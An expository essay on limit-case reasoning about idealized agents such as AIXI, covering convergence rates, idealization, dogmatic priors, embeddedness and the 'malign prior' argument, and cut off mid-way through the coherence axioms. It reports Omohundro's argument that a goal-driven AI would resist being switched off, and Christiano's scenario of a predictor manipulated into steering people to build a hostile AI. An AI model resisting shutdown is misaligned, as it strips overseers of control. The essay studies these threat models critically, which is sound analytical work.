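# Limit-Case Reasoning About Idealized Agents and What It Implies for Real Training Runs

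## What a limit-case argument is and how a limit relates to finite cases

A limit-case argument draws a conclusion about real systems from the behaviour of an ideal one. The ideal is the limit as some resource, such as data, computation, optimization or reflection, grows without bound. Writers on advanced AI often reason this way, partly because mathematicians can prove things about an ideal agent that nobody can prove about a particular neural network. Real systems run on finite hardware and result from one particular course of training, so applying conclusions about the ideal to them needs separate justification.

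In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute conference talk, Omohundro (2009) asked what would happen if engineers built a very capable robot whose only goal was to play chess. He argued that an agent with inconsistent preferences wastes resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and never end up better off. An AI that can rewrite itself has a reason to remove such flaws, and "the limit of that" is a rational economic agent, which ranks outcomes by a single numerical score, its utility function. If the score counts chess games, the robot will resist anyone who tries to switch it off, because it can't play chess without power. Omohundro meant this conclusion to apply to almost every sufficiently powerful AI system, and he reached it by reasoning about a perfectly rational agent.

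Four ideals recur in this literature. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is an idealized agent, meaning a mathematically defined agent without some limit that every real agent has. It considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and plans for the most reward, however much computation that takes. The coherent agent chooses so consistently that all its choices amount to maximizing the expected value of one utility function. The perfectly optimized policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation the agent can be in, and no other rule does better on the stated objective. Extrapolated volition is what a person or group would want if they knew more, reasoned better and had reflected further.

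### Three uses of a limit

Omohundro used his limit, the rational agent, to forecast how real systems would behave, because he expected them to approach it. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) treat AIXI similarly in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what may follow human-level AI. They write that knowledge of AI in the limit "becomes more and more relevant" as systems grow more powerful, though they add that a significant gap between AIXI theory and AI practice persists. Such a forecast needs evidence that something pushes real systems towards the ideal and will bring them close to it with the time and hardware that will be available.

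Omohundro identified one pressure toward the ideal. He observed that competitors and natural selection penalize only the irrationalities that somebody is currently exploiting, whereas an AI that inspects its own structure can look for all of them. But he added that the AI would do this if it was "not too expensive in terms of resources". An agent that stops repairing itself once repairs use more resources than they save will fall short of the ideal, and the argument doesn't establish by how much. Because this pressure comes from self-inspection, the forecast needs an extra step to cover a model that its developers adjust from outside, which is under different pressures.

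A limit can also serve as a test. In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Yudkowsky proposes asking whether a design would stay safe if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome. The test doesn't assume that this will happen. He writes that if NASA's engineers learned that an alignment of four planets would crash their code and blow up a rocket, they would fix the bug even if no such alignment were due for a century. The test does need a reason to think that failure at the extreme exposes a fault that also matters in ordinary conditions. An obvious objection is that every bridge collapses under an infinite load, and no engineer calls that a design flaw. Yudkowsky would answer that engineers know roughly how much a bridge will carry, while nobody can be confident of an upper bound on an advanced AI's powers, so its safety shouldn't depend on a guess about that bound.

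A test must also be one that some design can pass. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian complained that AI had taken perfect rationality as its standard even though no real machine could meet it. They proposed bounded optimality instead, which an agent achieves if its program is the best one that its particular machine could run in its particular environment. The omnipotence test is less open to their complaint than it may seem, because a design doesn't have to use unlimited power well to pass. It can pass by noticing that something strange has happened and suspending itself.

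A limit can serve as a bound that no real system can exceed. Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI as the upper bound on one formal measure of intelligence, the reward an agent can expect on average across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Such a bound needs a proof that covers every real system, and it has to measure what one cares about. AIXI gets the highest average reward but not the highest reward in every environment, so a program written for a single game may outscore it at that game without contradicting the theorem. Bounds can also rule out solutions. *Unbounded analysis*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, observes that a problem nobody could solve with infinite computing power is certainly beyond a real computer.

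Support for one use of a limit-case argument does not justify another use. A proof that no agent can outscore AIXI gives no reason to expect real agents to resemble it. Similarly, the observation that current models are nothing like omniscient planners is an objection to a forecast, but it does not answer Yudkowsky, whose test does not depend on models resembling such planners.

### What happens in a training run

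Most of the real systems in question are neural networks, mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters in many small steps. Developers of a language model usually start with pretraining, in which the network predicts the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents and a training program adjusts the parameters to reduce the network's errors. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller body of material chosen to shape its behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the model acts, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

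AIXI observes its reward and plans to get more of it, whereas in language model training, reward determines how the parameters change, and the model may never observe it. Genewein and colleagues regard pretraining as a resource-bounded approximation of the ideal predictor inside AIXI. They call it an open question how far reinforcement learning teaches models to plan as AIXI does.

Training also involves random choices, typically including the starting values of the parameters and the order of the data. The software generates these choices from a number called the random seed, and two runs that differ only in their seed can produce different networks. A model's training trajectory is the sequence of states it passes through, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of the model from one point in that sequence. Every run has a finite number of parameters, a finite amount of data and a finite number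 of steps. A theorem about the limit describes what happens as at least one of these goes to infinity.

### How fast a limit arrives

A sequence of numbers has the limit zero if, for any margin, however small, the numbers eventually come within that margin of zero and stay there. The definition doesn't specify how soon this happens. Suppose one method of estimating a position misses by 100/n metres after n measurements, and another always misses by 0.1 metres. Only the first method's error has the limit zero, but it is still 1 metre after 100 measurements and doesn't fall to 0.1 metres until n = 1,000. Someone with 500 measurements would do better with the second method, even though it never improves. If the first method instead missed by 100 billion/n metres, its error would still have the limit zero, but it would take a trillion measurements to match the second.

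The statement that the error goes to zero is an asymptotic result, a theorem about what happens as time or resources go to infinity. The formula 100/n is a finite-time bound, because it gives the largest possible error after a stated amount of data. The difference is large in the theory of ideal agents. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, examines agents whose decisions become as good as possible as time goes to infinity. An agent could waste its first billion years and still meet this standard. The thesis points out that any finite number of steps is irrelevant under the standard, so "the agent can be arbitrarily lazy."

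Often nobody can give a rate of convergence. The mathematician Terence Tao explains why in his essay *Soft analysis, hard analysis, and the finite convergence principle* (2007). Any sequence that never falls and stays between 0 and 1 converges. But no fixed number of steps is enough to bring every such sequence close to its limit, because a sequence can stay at 0 for as long as you like and then jump to 1.

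A weaker claim holds for all of them. Between steps 1 and 1,024, the step count doubles ten times. If such a sequence rose by more than 0.1 during every doubling, it would rise by more than 1 in total, which it can't. So it must rise by 0.1 or less during at least one doubling. Tao calls this temporary stability metastability, and shows that a long enough sequence must contain a stable stretch of any length chosen in advance. The same arithmetic works for a curve that only falls, such as an idealized, noise-free record of a model's error. Because such a curve must have a long flat stretch somewhere, finding one is poor evidence that the curve has stopped falling for good.

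In worse cases, a rate exists but no computer program can calculate it. *A computational study of a class of recursive inequalities* (2022) presents sequences that converge to zero and that a computer can generate term by term, but no program can calculate how many terms it takes for them to stay within a given distance of zero. To construct an example, we can number all computer programs and look at which of the first n finish at exactly their nth step. The nth term is 1/m, where m is the lowest number among those programs, or 0 if there are none. Each program finishes at most once, so the terms converge to zero. If we could calculate how many terms this takes, we would have, for every program, a step by which it must finish if it ever does. Running the program to that step would show whether it ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine this.

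The problem also affects the ideal agents themselves. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that no program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on what AIXI would do. A program can do this for an agent that comes within a small margin of optimal, but again with no guarantee of how soon the guesses will settle.

Philosophers of physics have studied this question for longer, since physicists routinely treat a gas or a magnet as though it had infinitely many particles. In *Less is Different* (2011), Jeremy Butterfield defends the practice, arguing that the infinite description is mathematically convenient and empirically correct, and that the interesting behaviour already appears, in a weaker form, in large finite systems. In *Had We But World Enough, and Time... But We Don't!* (2018), Palacios agrees about phase transitions such as boiling, where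 real particle numbers are large enough, but disagrees about limits in which time goes to infinity. The limiting behaviour may appear after a finite time that is still longer than any realistic time scale, so the justification has to include how quickly the system approaches the limit.

A model can also break down on the way to its limit. One of Butterfield's examples is a roulette wheel that spins faster and faster, so that the chances of the two colours approach one half each. At high enough speeds, the model conflicts with relativity because it uses Newtonian mechanics. This doesn't matter, because the odds are already nearly even at speeds a real wheel can reach. For AI, the same question is whether the ideal behaviour appears before physical limits on energy and computation are reached. Genewein and colleagues give evidence on both sides. They report that brute-force approximations of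 AIXI need very rapidly growing computation for merely linear gains in intelligence, which counts against forecasts that rely on such approximations. They also argue that training a large enough predictor could in principle reach the universal limit, but this leaves open how quickly training would approach it.

### When two quantities go to infinity

Suppose an agent has a 1-in-k chance of causing an irreversible accident on any given day, that better training raises k, and that the agent works for T days. Its chance of a clean record is (1 − 1/k) multiplied by itself T times. This chance falls to zero as T grows with k fixed, so every agent eventually fails, but it rises to one as k grows with T fixed, so a perfectly trained agent never fails. An author can therefore reach an alarming or a reassuring conclusion by choosing which quantity to send to infinity first. An agent with k = 1,000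 that works for 1,000 days has about a 37 percent chance of a clean record, which is far from either limit.

The same problem arises in physics. The laws governing individual particles work equally well forwards and backwards in time, yet hot coffee cools and does not reheat itself. *Irreversibility, equilibrium and measurement in quantum mechanics* (2026) traces this one-way behaviour to the order in which two limits are taken. It appears if the system's size goes to infinity before time does, and the reverse order gives a different result.

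Theorists often let a neural network's width (the number of units in a layer) and depth (the number of layers) go to infinity to make the mathematics manageable. *Width and Depth Limits Commute in Residual Networks* (Hayou, 2023) proves that the order of the two limits makes no difference for residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to its input, as long as the layers are scaled suitably. The paper cites earlier work suggesting that the order does matter for certain networks before training starts. Where it matters, wide shallow networks and narrow deep ones would behave quite differently, and a theorem that takes width to infinity first could mislead anyone working with a deep network. The result for residual networks explains why theory that takes width first has been useful in practice even for networks about as deep as they are wide.

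*Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (2026) extends the question to training, for a simplified class of networks. Its definition of commuting requires the network's output to approach one fixed value as width and depth both grow, whatever their relative sizes, while the number of training steps stays fixed. Such a result can justify ignoring the order of the width and depth limits at step 10,000, for example, but it does not settle what happens if training time also goes to infinity.

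### The limit of a property and the property of a limit

So far we have considered a number that approaches another number. Many arguments about AI are instead about the properties of an infinite object, such as an agent with unlimited computation. Norton's philosophy of science paper *Approximation and Idealization* (2012) separates the two procedures. In Norton's terms, an approximation is an inexact description of the real system, while an idealization is a different system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties inexactly describe the real one. Taking the limit of a property gives an approximation. An idealization also requires a limiting system whose property matches that limit.

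Norton uses solid shapes to show how this can go wrong. In one example, a sphere of radius 1 is stretched into a capsule, a cylinder with a rounded cap at each end. As the capsule lengthens, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 2. The limiting object, an infinitely long cylinder of radius 1, also has a ratio of 2, so in this case taking the limit of the ratios gives the same answer as calculating the ratio of the limiting object.

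Stretching the sphere in one direction turns it into a cigar-shaped ellipsoid with half-length a. Its volume is 4πa/3, and its surface area approaches π²a as a grows, so the ratio of area to volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. But the limiting object is the same infinite cylinder as before, with ratio 2. Someone who used the cylinder to estimate the ratio for very long ellipsoids would be wrong by about 15 percent, and making the ellipsoids longer would not remove the error.

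| Shape | Ratio at size 10 | Ratio at size 100 | Limit of the ratio | Ratio of the limiting object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule (size = length of its cylinder) | 2.118 | 2.013 | 2 | 2 |
| Ellipsoid (size = half-length) | 2.367 | 2.356 | 3π/4 ≈ 2.356 | 2 |
| Sphere (size = radius) | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0 | No such object |

The discrepancy comes from the taper. Halfway from the centre to the tip, an ellipsoid has a radius of about 0.87, whether it is ten units long or ten million. Lengthening the ellipsoid moves the narrowing further out, so a huge one looks like a cylinder near its middle, but the narrowing always makes up the same share of the whole. The infinite cylinder has no taper because it has no tips.

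As a sphere's radius r grows, its ratio of surface area to volume, 3/r, tends to zero. But there is no infinite sphere with a ratio of zero, because a sphere is the set of points at a fixed distance from a centre, and no point is infinitely far away.

One of Norton's physical cases is a chain of masses joined by springs. A finite chain conserves energy and stays at rest until something disturbs it, but an infinite chain can start moving by itself. *Dynamics of states of infinite quantum systems* (2026) quotes the philosopher John Earman's rule that an effect is not a genuine physical effect if it disappears once the idealization is removed. This rule excludes the infinite chain's spontaneous motion but allows harmless idealizations. For example, an infinite magnet's response to an outside field becomes infinite at a critical temperature, and a large real magnet's response has a very tall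 peak at nearly the same temperature.

An argument about ideal agents can go wrong in the same way as the ellipsoid example. One could measure how often increasingly capable systems resist shutdown and estimate what value that frequency approaches, or one could prove what an agent with unlimited computation would do. The two answers need not agree, and at least one feature of AIXI is a reason for caution. Genewein and colleagues note that AIXI can form hypotheses only about computable things and is itself uncomputable, so it cannot regard itself as part of its environment. Every agent that people can actually run is computable, so it does not have this particular limitation, though it may have others.

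Sometimes there may be no limiting object, as with the growing sphere. Extrapolated volition may have this problem, since a person's reflection might never arrive at a final set of values. Some limit claims about reflection would still be meaningful, because a person's view on one question could settle under longer and longer reflection while the rest of their values kept shifting. Fletcher (2018), in *Minimal Approximations and Norton's Dome*, argues that an infinite approximation can be useful even when no consistent model corresponds to it.

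## AIXI: what its theorems guarantee and what a computable system inherits

AIXI is the most exactly specified of the four ideals, so we can check which of its properties a system with finite computing power keeps. Hutter set it out in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) and also co-wrote several of the papers that later exposed its weaknesses. AIXI's guarantees about prediction have held up well, and some real predictors share them, but its guarantees about action are much weaker than they first looked.

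### How AIXI chooses an action

In each cycle, AIXI sends an action to its environment, which returns a percept consisting of an observation and a reward. An agent that knew how the environment responds could calculate the expected total reward of every plan and follow the best one. Hutter (2003) points out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that the problem is hard because the agent usually doesn't know how the environment responds.

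AIXI treats every program that reads actions and outputs percepts as a hypothesis about the environment. Before any evidence arrives, a program ℓ bits long gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), the chance of writing that program by flipping a fair coin for each bit. A 10-bit program therefore gets eight times the weight of a 13-bit one. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) traces this approach to Epicurus, who advised keeping every hypothesis that fits the evidence, and to Ockham, who preferred the simplest. A program's length depends on the programming language, so the definition also needs a reference machine, an idealized computer that can run any program and that fixes the language.

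AIXI uses Bayesian updating. After each percept, it drops the programs whose output conflicts with that percept, then divides each remaining program's weight by the remaining total to get its probability. Randomness needs no special treatment, because an environment that behaves like a coin corresponds to many programs, each containing a different list of outcomes.

AIXI then plans over all the surviving programs at once. In cycle k it takes the action

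argmax(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(eₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| k, m | The current cycle, and the last cycle whose reward counts |
| aₖ, eₖ, rₖ | The action, percept and reward in cycle k |
| q | A program that outputs the percepts e₁ to eₘ when it reads the actions a₁ to aₘ |
| ℓ(q) | The length of q in bits |
| Σ(q) | A sum over every such program, which gives the weight of one complete history |
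| Σ(eₖ) | A sum over every percept that could arrive in cycle k |
| max(aₖ₊₁) | The value of the best action in the next cycle |
| argmax(aₖ) | The action that makes everything to its right as large as possible |

The formula is easiest to read from the right. It weights each possible history by the programs that would produce it and multiplies that weight by the history's total reward. It then works backwards from cycle m, averaging over the environment's possible responses and choosing the agent's best action at each step.

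For example, suppose only two programs fit AIXI's observations so far. Under both, a left button always gives a reward of 0.5. A right button gives 0 under the first program, which is 10 bits long, and 1 under the second, which is 12 bits long. The first program has four times the weight of the second, so its probability is 0.8. With one press remaining, AIXI presses left, because 0.5 is more than the expected 0.2 from pressing right. With ten presses remaining, pressing left every time yields 5. Trying the right button once and then using the better button yields 10 with probability 0.2 and 4.5 with probability 0.8, an average of 5.6, so AIXI tries it. AIXI needs no separate rule to make it explore, but how much it explores depends on the weights. On a reference machine where the first program still takes 10 bits but the second takes 20, AIXI would try the right button only if it had more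 than 1,024 presses left.

### A cap on total error

Without the actions, this method is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 for predicting a sequence from its past. If a computable process generates a sequence of bits, the predictor's error at each step is the difference between the true probability that the next bit is 0 and the probability the predictor gives it. Solomonoff proved that the expected sum of the squared errors, over all time, is at most ½ · ln 2 · K, or about 0.35K, plus a constant that doesn't depend on the process. Here K is the length of the shortest program that computes the process's probabilities.

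Hutter gives a short proof for deterministic sequences. The probability that the predictor gives to the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities p that it gives to each correct bit. This product is at least 2^(−K), because the shortest program for the sequence contributes that much by itself. Taking logarithms shows that the sum of −ln p over all the steps is at most K · ln 2. Since (1 − p)² is never more than half of −ln p, the total squared error is at most half of K · ln 2.

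For a process with K = 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes of code, the cap is about 347. Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* gives a cap of K · ln 2, or about 693, because it adds up the errors on both possible bits and so counts each error twice.

In the previous section's terms, the result is a finite-time bound on the number of bad predictions but only an asymptotic result about their timing. For K = 1,000, the expected number of steps on which the predictor is off by more than 0.1 is at most about 34,700. Those errors could all come at the start, or some could come after a trillion correct predictions. Consider a sequence of a trillion zeros followed by ones forever. Specifying the switching point adds at most about 50 bits to the program for endless zeros, which raises the cap on expected total squared error by about 17. After a trillion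 zeros, the ideal predictor is almost certain of another zero, so its error at the switch is nearly 1.

No computable predictor can match this guarantee for every computable sequence, since a program can always run the predictor and output the opposite of what it predicts. But a computable predictor can have the same kind of guarantee over a shorter list of hypotheses. Hutter proves that if the true process is on the list and starts with weight w, the cap is ln(1/w). With a million equally weighted hypotheses, the cap is only about 13.8. If the list contains only a close approximation of the true process, the cap rises by the total mismatch between the two, provided that total is finite. This condition is hard to meet for something like human language, because a hypothesis that is slightly wrong about every word accumulates mismatch without limit, and the cap no longer applies.

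### Why the guarantee weakens when the agent acts

Unlike a predictor, which sees the correct answer after every guess, an agent sees only what follows from the action it took. Hutter noted in a 2003 paper that no bound on losses comparable to the one for predictors can hold for agents in general. His main claim in the paper was still that AIXI should turn out to be universally optimal, and he described its dependence on the reference machine as slight.

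Prediction depends only slightly on the choice of universal machine. A program written for one machine will run on another with a fixed-length interpreter, so changing machines changes K by at most the interpreter's length. But Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the same small change can completely alter what AIXI does.

For any computable policy, there is an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's usual mixture of hypotheses as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. A new prior can give this environment a weight of 1/2 and the usual mixture a weight of 0.005, so that the environment has about 99 percent of the probability. Both make identical predictions while the agent follows the policy, so nothing it observes can change their relative weights. If rewards run from 0 to 1, departing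 from the policy can earn an expected average of at most 0.0099. With this prior, AIXI will therefore follow the policy for as long as it expects the policy to earn more than 0.01.

Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior, and the policy it enforces can be a bad one. In one of their examples, the task rewards each correctly predicted bit, and the policy gets only every third bit right. An AIXI with the matching prior gets a third of the available reward, while random guessing would get half. The choice of prior affects the previous section's measure of intelligence, average reward across computable environments, just as severely. An AIXI built on one reference machine can score close to the minimum when the measure uses another, and on some machine a policy that does nothing scores close to the maximum.

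Allowing only machines that translate easily into an ordinary one would not exclude all such priors, because the translation can be short in both directions. Leike and Hutter calculate that running the ordinary machine's programs on the rigged machine takes about 7 extra bits for a threshold of 0.01, which raises the cap on total prediction error by less than 3. The translation in the other direction has to include a description of the policy, but this is short if the policy is simple. So two versions of AIXI can have almost the same guarantee about prediction and still behave completely differently.

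The paper also shows that an optimality result for AIXI that seemed not to depend on the choice of universal Turing machine is trivial. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI has this property, and Leike and Hutter prove that every policy has it. For any policy and any rival, there is a history after which they choose different actions. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives the maximum reward forever for the first policy's action and nothing for the rival's. The rival does worse there, so it can't dominate the first policy. Pareto optimality across all computable environments therefore doesn't distinguish AIXI from an agent that acts at random.

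AIXI's estimate of the reward it will earn by continuing as it does is still guaranteed to converge to the true value. But it may never learn what it would have earned by acting otherwise, unless a separate rule makes it explore. The threat also fails against an agent that maximizes only the next reward, since punishment in later cycles can't deter it. A forecast that advanced AI will behave like AIXI therefore has to specify which version of AIXI, and the theory offers no agreed way to choose one. Leike and Hutter call the construction of their rigged machines unnatural, but they report that an earlier attempt to define a natural machine failed.

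### The cost of a computable version

Hutter's original work on AIXI also included AIXItl, a version that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps per cycle. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of future reward. A program qualifies only if there is a proof, no longer than a set limit, that it never overestimates this reward. In every cycle, AIXItl runs all the qualified programs and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate.

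Hutter proves that the resulting agent is at least as good, as measured by these justified estimates, as any qualified program of that size and speed. It takes on the order of 2^l · t steps per cycle. For l = 100, which is less than 13 bytes of code, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs to run. A computer performing 10¹⁸ operations a second would need about 40,000 years to choose one action, even if each program took a single operation. Checking the proofs in advance takes even more computation, because a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program.

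The optimality theorem also doesn't cover programs that act well but lack a short proof that they never overstate their expected reward, because AIXItl excludes them from its candidates. Nobody knows how to write such proofs for large neural networks, so AIXItl could in principle do worse than one of them.

Hutter reported in 2012 that one of the more practical approximations of AIXI had learned noughts and crosses, a version of Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. These results show that the design can guide working software on small problems. But AIXI's theorem doesn't cover that software, which has only whatever guarantee holds for its own, narrower set of hypotheses.

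### An agent outside its own world

Because AIXI is uncomputable, none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who presses buttons and watches the screen but has no reason to think the game is simulating the player. Critics have worried that such an agent, installed in a robot, might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what happens.

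Making the agent computable doesn't automatically let it model itself in full. Suppose an agent considers every environment that a program of at most l bits can simulate in t steps per cycle. Hutter calculates that such an agent needs around 2^l · t steps or more per cycle, so a program that simulated it in full would be too slow to be among the environments it considers. An agent can still have a rough model of itself, as people do, but AIXI's theorems do not cover that case.

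The most direct repair is to let one universal distribution predict the whole history, including the agent's actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. Researchers had generally assumed that it would fail, and the paper identifies one way it could. In the test environment, the agent outputs a bit and the environment returns the same bit. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions, the joint distribution never settles on the prediction that the next bit will be a copy. Standard AIXI avoids this problem because the copying program keeps its weight whatever the agent does. In joint AIXI, a hypothesis also gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts the actions, so some action sequences can interfere with what the agent learns about its environment.

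Rescaling the universal distribution fixes part of this. Some programs run forever without producing another symbol, so the distribution's probabilities for the next symbol add up to less than one. If we rescale them to add up to one, joint AIXI learns every deterministic environment, whatever the actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to stochastic environments, but leave the question open. They also note that the harmful sequences are worst cases that joint AIXI might never choose, so nobody has shown that it fails when it chooses its own actions.

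A deeper repair uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will output, including programs that consult the same oracle. It avoids contradictions by answering at random when any fixed answer would make itself false. If the hypotheses are programs with access to such an oracle, an AIXI-like agent with the same access is one of those programs, so the hypotheses again include the agent's world. Wyeth and Hutter report an algorithm that approximates one of these oracles ever more closely if it runs for long enough. But the agent still has unlimited computation, so this repair does not settle how a bounded agent should reason about improving itself.

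*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to build agents that predict their own actions as well as everything else. Each agent's prior covers whole universes that include the agent itself. Two such agents can predict each other consistently because each one's hypotheses include the true universe, which contains them both. Two standard AIXI agents cannot do this, because each is uncomputable and lies outside the other's hypotheses.

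The repair also changes how the ideal agent is predicted to behave towards a copy of itself. Suppose two identical agents each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that regards its choice as independent of the other's will defect. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe can treat their own choice as evidence about what a copy will do, and so can find it rational to cooperate. Using standard AIXI to forecast how copies of one AI model will treat each other would therefore rely on an assumption of independence that the repaired version drops. The repaired version may also match current systems more closely, because a language model acting as an agent predicts its own actions and their results in a single stream of text.

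### Pretraining and the endpoint of intelligence

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter, makes the fullest recent case that this theory applies to current AI. It describes machine intelligence as a continuum with AIXI at its end, and superintelligence as a region between the human level and that endpoint.

Their argument starts from the claim that pretraining approximates the ideal predictor. Pretraining reduces log-loss, which is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct next symbol. The same quantity appears in the proof of Solomonoff's bound, and reducing it on data from many different sources produces an approximately Bayesian predictor. The report then cites work showing that the predictor can do most of what AIXI does, which would leave a fairly thin layer of planning to add. They infer from these results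 that current methods could reach superintelligence without meeting a fundamental theoretical obstacle.

They say this holds only if the network can represent good enough predictors and the training procedure is powerful enough to find them. They call the arguments "neither complete nor conclusive" and acknowledge that AIXI theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't immediately provide a design for a modern engine. Unlike AIXI, current models also struggle to learn continually, handle very long inputs and plan reliably.

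The report also warns against comparing AIXI directly with a finished model. AIXI is a method of learning, so its proper counterpart is a training algorithm. For a fair comparison with a finished model, AIXI should first receive the same training data. Even then, the theorem implies only that AIXI will eventually beat more specialized systems, as the set of tests grows towards all computable tasks. The report accepts that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to be useful in the actual world.

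The 2015 results complicate the idea of a single endpoint, because each reference machine has its own AIXI, and one machine's AIXI can score near the bottom of another machine's scale. "Closer to AIXI" therefore has no fixed meaning until someone chooses a machine. Genewein and colleagues concede that the choice may matter in practice, and suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources as a possible remedy. This is a good remedy for prediction, because evidence outweighs the prior at the rate that Solomonoff's bound describes, but it is incomplete for action. A dogmatic prior can survive any amount of data about what happens to an agent that obeys it, so the data would have to cover the results of other choices. Records of many people and programs acting differently might provide this, if the system applies their experience to its own case.

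Trained networks also have something like a prior, since their design and training procedure favour some patterns over others that fit the data equally well. In *Better priors as a safety problem*, Christiano argues that this implicit prior is the wrong one, and that it makes networks need more data and generalize in ways their developers wouldn't endorse, which is a problem for alignment as well as efficiency.

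### The malign prior

If pretraining approximates universal prediction, a flaw in the universal predictor might reappear in a trained model. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed one such flaw in 2016. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, an Alignment Forum post, later developed his argument with examples. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter restate it for a system that learns to imitate people by predicting what they will do.

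According to this argument, some of the programs that fit the data simulate entire universes, and intelligent beings may evolve in some of those universes. These beings might work out that a predictor somewhere is weighing programs like the one that simulates their universe. They could then broadcast data chosen to match what the predictor is observing. If the match is good, the predictor gives their universe more weight as an explanation, and the data they broadcast begins to influence its predictions. At an important moment, the beings could broadcast a false continuation, chosen so that people who act on the prediction build an AI that serves the beings.

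Whether this could work depends on program length. A straightforward explanation of the data has to specify the laws of physics and where in the universe the data come from. Suppose this takes 1,000 bits, and a simple universe whose inhabitants broadcast the right data takes 990. The second explanation would then have 1,024 times the weight of the first, and the predictor would predict the false continuation. Solomonoff's bound doesn't prevent this, because with K = 1,000 it allows an expected total of up to about 1,400 errors larger than one half. These errors can come at any time, and the inhabitants might need only a few.

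Cohen and Hutter reply that the broadcasting explanation can't be the shorter one. The beings don't know which data the predictor is observing, so they would have to pick a world at random from those that are important and open to manipulation, and happen to pick ours. A simpler hypothesis is that the data come from a random world of that kind, with no beings involved. Both hypotheses have to specify which world the data come from and where in it they originate, so Cohen and Hutter argue that Christiano was mistaken to treat the length of the location's specification as an opportunity for the beings.

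The dispute then depends on how many bits it takes to specify the important and manipulable worlds. Cohen and Hutter think that describing these worlds directly takes far fewer bits than describing beings who sample from them. A defender of Christiano could answer that "important and open to manipulation" is hard to define in code, while a few lines of physics might produce beings who work it out for themselves. Nobody has measured either description's length. Cohen and Hutter add that the beings would have to go ahead despite the resources the scheme would use and their inability to check whether it had worked, which makes the behaviour less likely but not impossible.

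They also object that, if the argument were right, we should believe that something like Descartes' demon has been feeding us our own experiences. This objection applies only to people who accept the universal prior as the standard for their own beliefs. Their more general case for imitation is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did so would be a very poor imitation of a human. This is a good reason to expect an accurate imitator to behave safely most of the time, but it is a weaker reply to an argument about one rare deviation. If, once in every billion predictions, a model gives the correct symbol a probability of one in a billion, its average log-loss rises by only about 0.00000002.

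If the ideal predictor does have this flaw, it arises partly because AIXI's weights penalize a program's length but not its running time. A very short program may be enough to simulate a universe until a civilization appears in it, but running it takes an enormous number of steps. Some alternative priors also penalize running time, and a strict enough penalty would remove nearly all of the broadcasting universes' weight. A neural network that performs a limited number of operations for each word can't run such a simulation. Its parameters would have to contain the beings' broadcast, or a shortcut for computing it, and training would have to put it there. According to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano regards the argument as only possibly correct for the systems that people will actually build.

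## Coherence arguments: from avoiding losses to maximizing a utility function

AIXI maximizes reward because Hutter defined it that way. Coherence arguments are meant to derive a similar ideal from a much weaker assumption, that a capable agent won't throw away things it values. If they succeed, they give a reason to expect that a system nobody designed as a maximizer will come to act like one. They identify a real pressure toward consistency, but its strength depends on how much an agent loses by being inconsistent, and it can disappear well before the agent maximizes a single utility function.

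### The four axioms

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out the underlying mathematics in the 1940s. It concerns lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A ≽ B means that the agent likes lottery A at least as much as lottery B. If B ≽ A also holds, the agent is indifferent between them. If it doesn't, the agent strictly prefers A, which is written A ≻ B.

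| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For all A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A | The agent can rank any two lotteries, with ties allowed |
| Transitivity | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C | Anything at least as good as B is at least as good as whatever B matches or beats |
| Independence | If A ≻ B, then pA + (1−p)C ≻ pB + (1−p)C, for every C and every p between 0 and 1 | Adding the same chance of a third lottery to both options doesn't change which is better |
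| Continuity | If A ≻ B ≻ C, then pA + (1−p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1−q)C, for some p and q between 0 and 1 | A small enough risk of the worst is worth taking for the best, and a large enough risk isn't |

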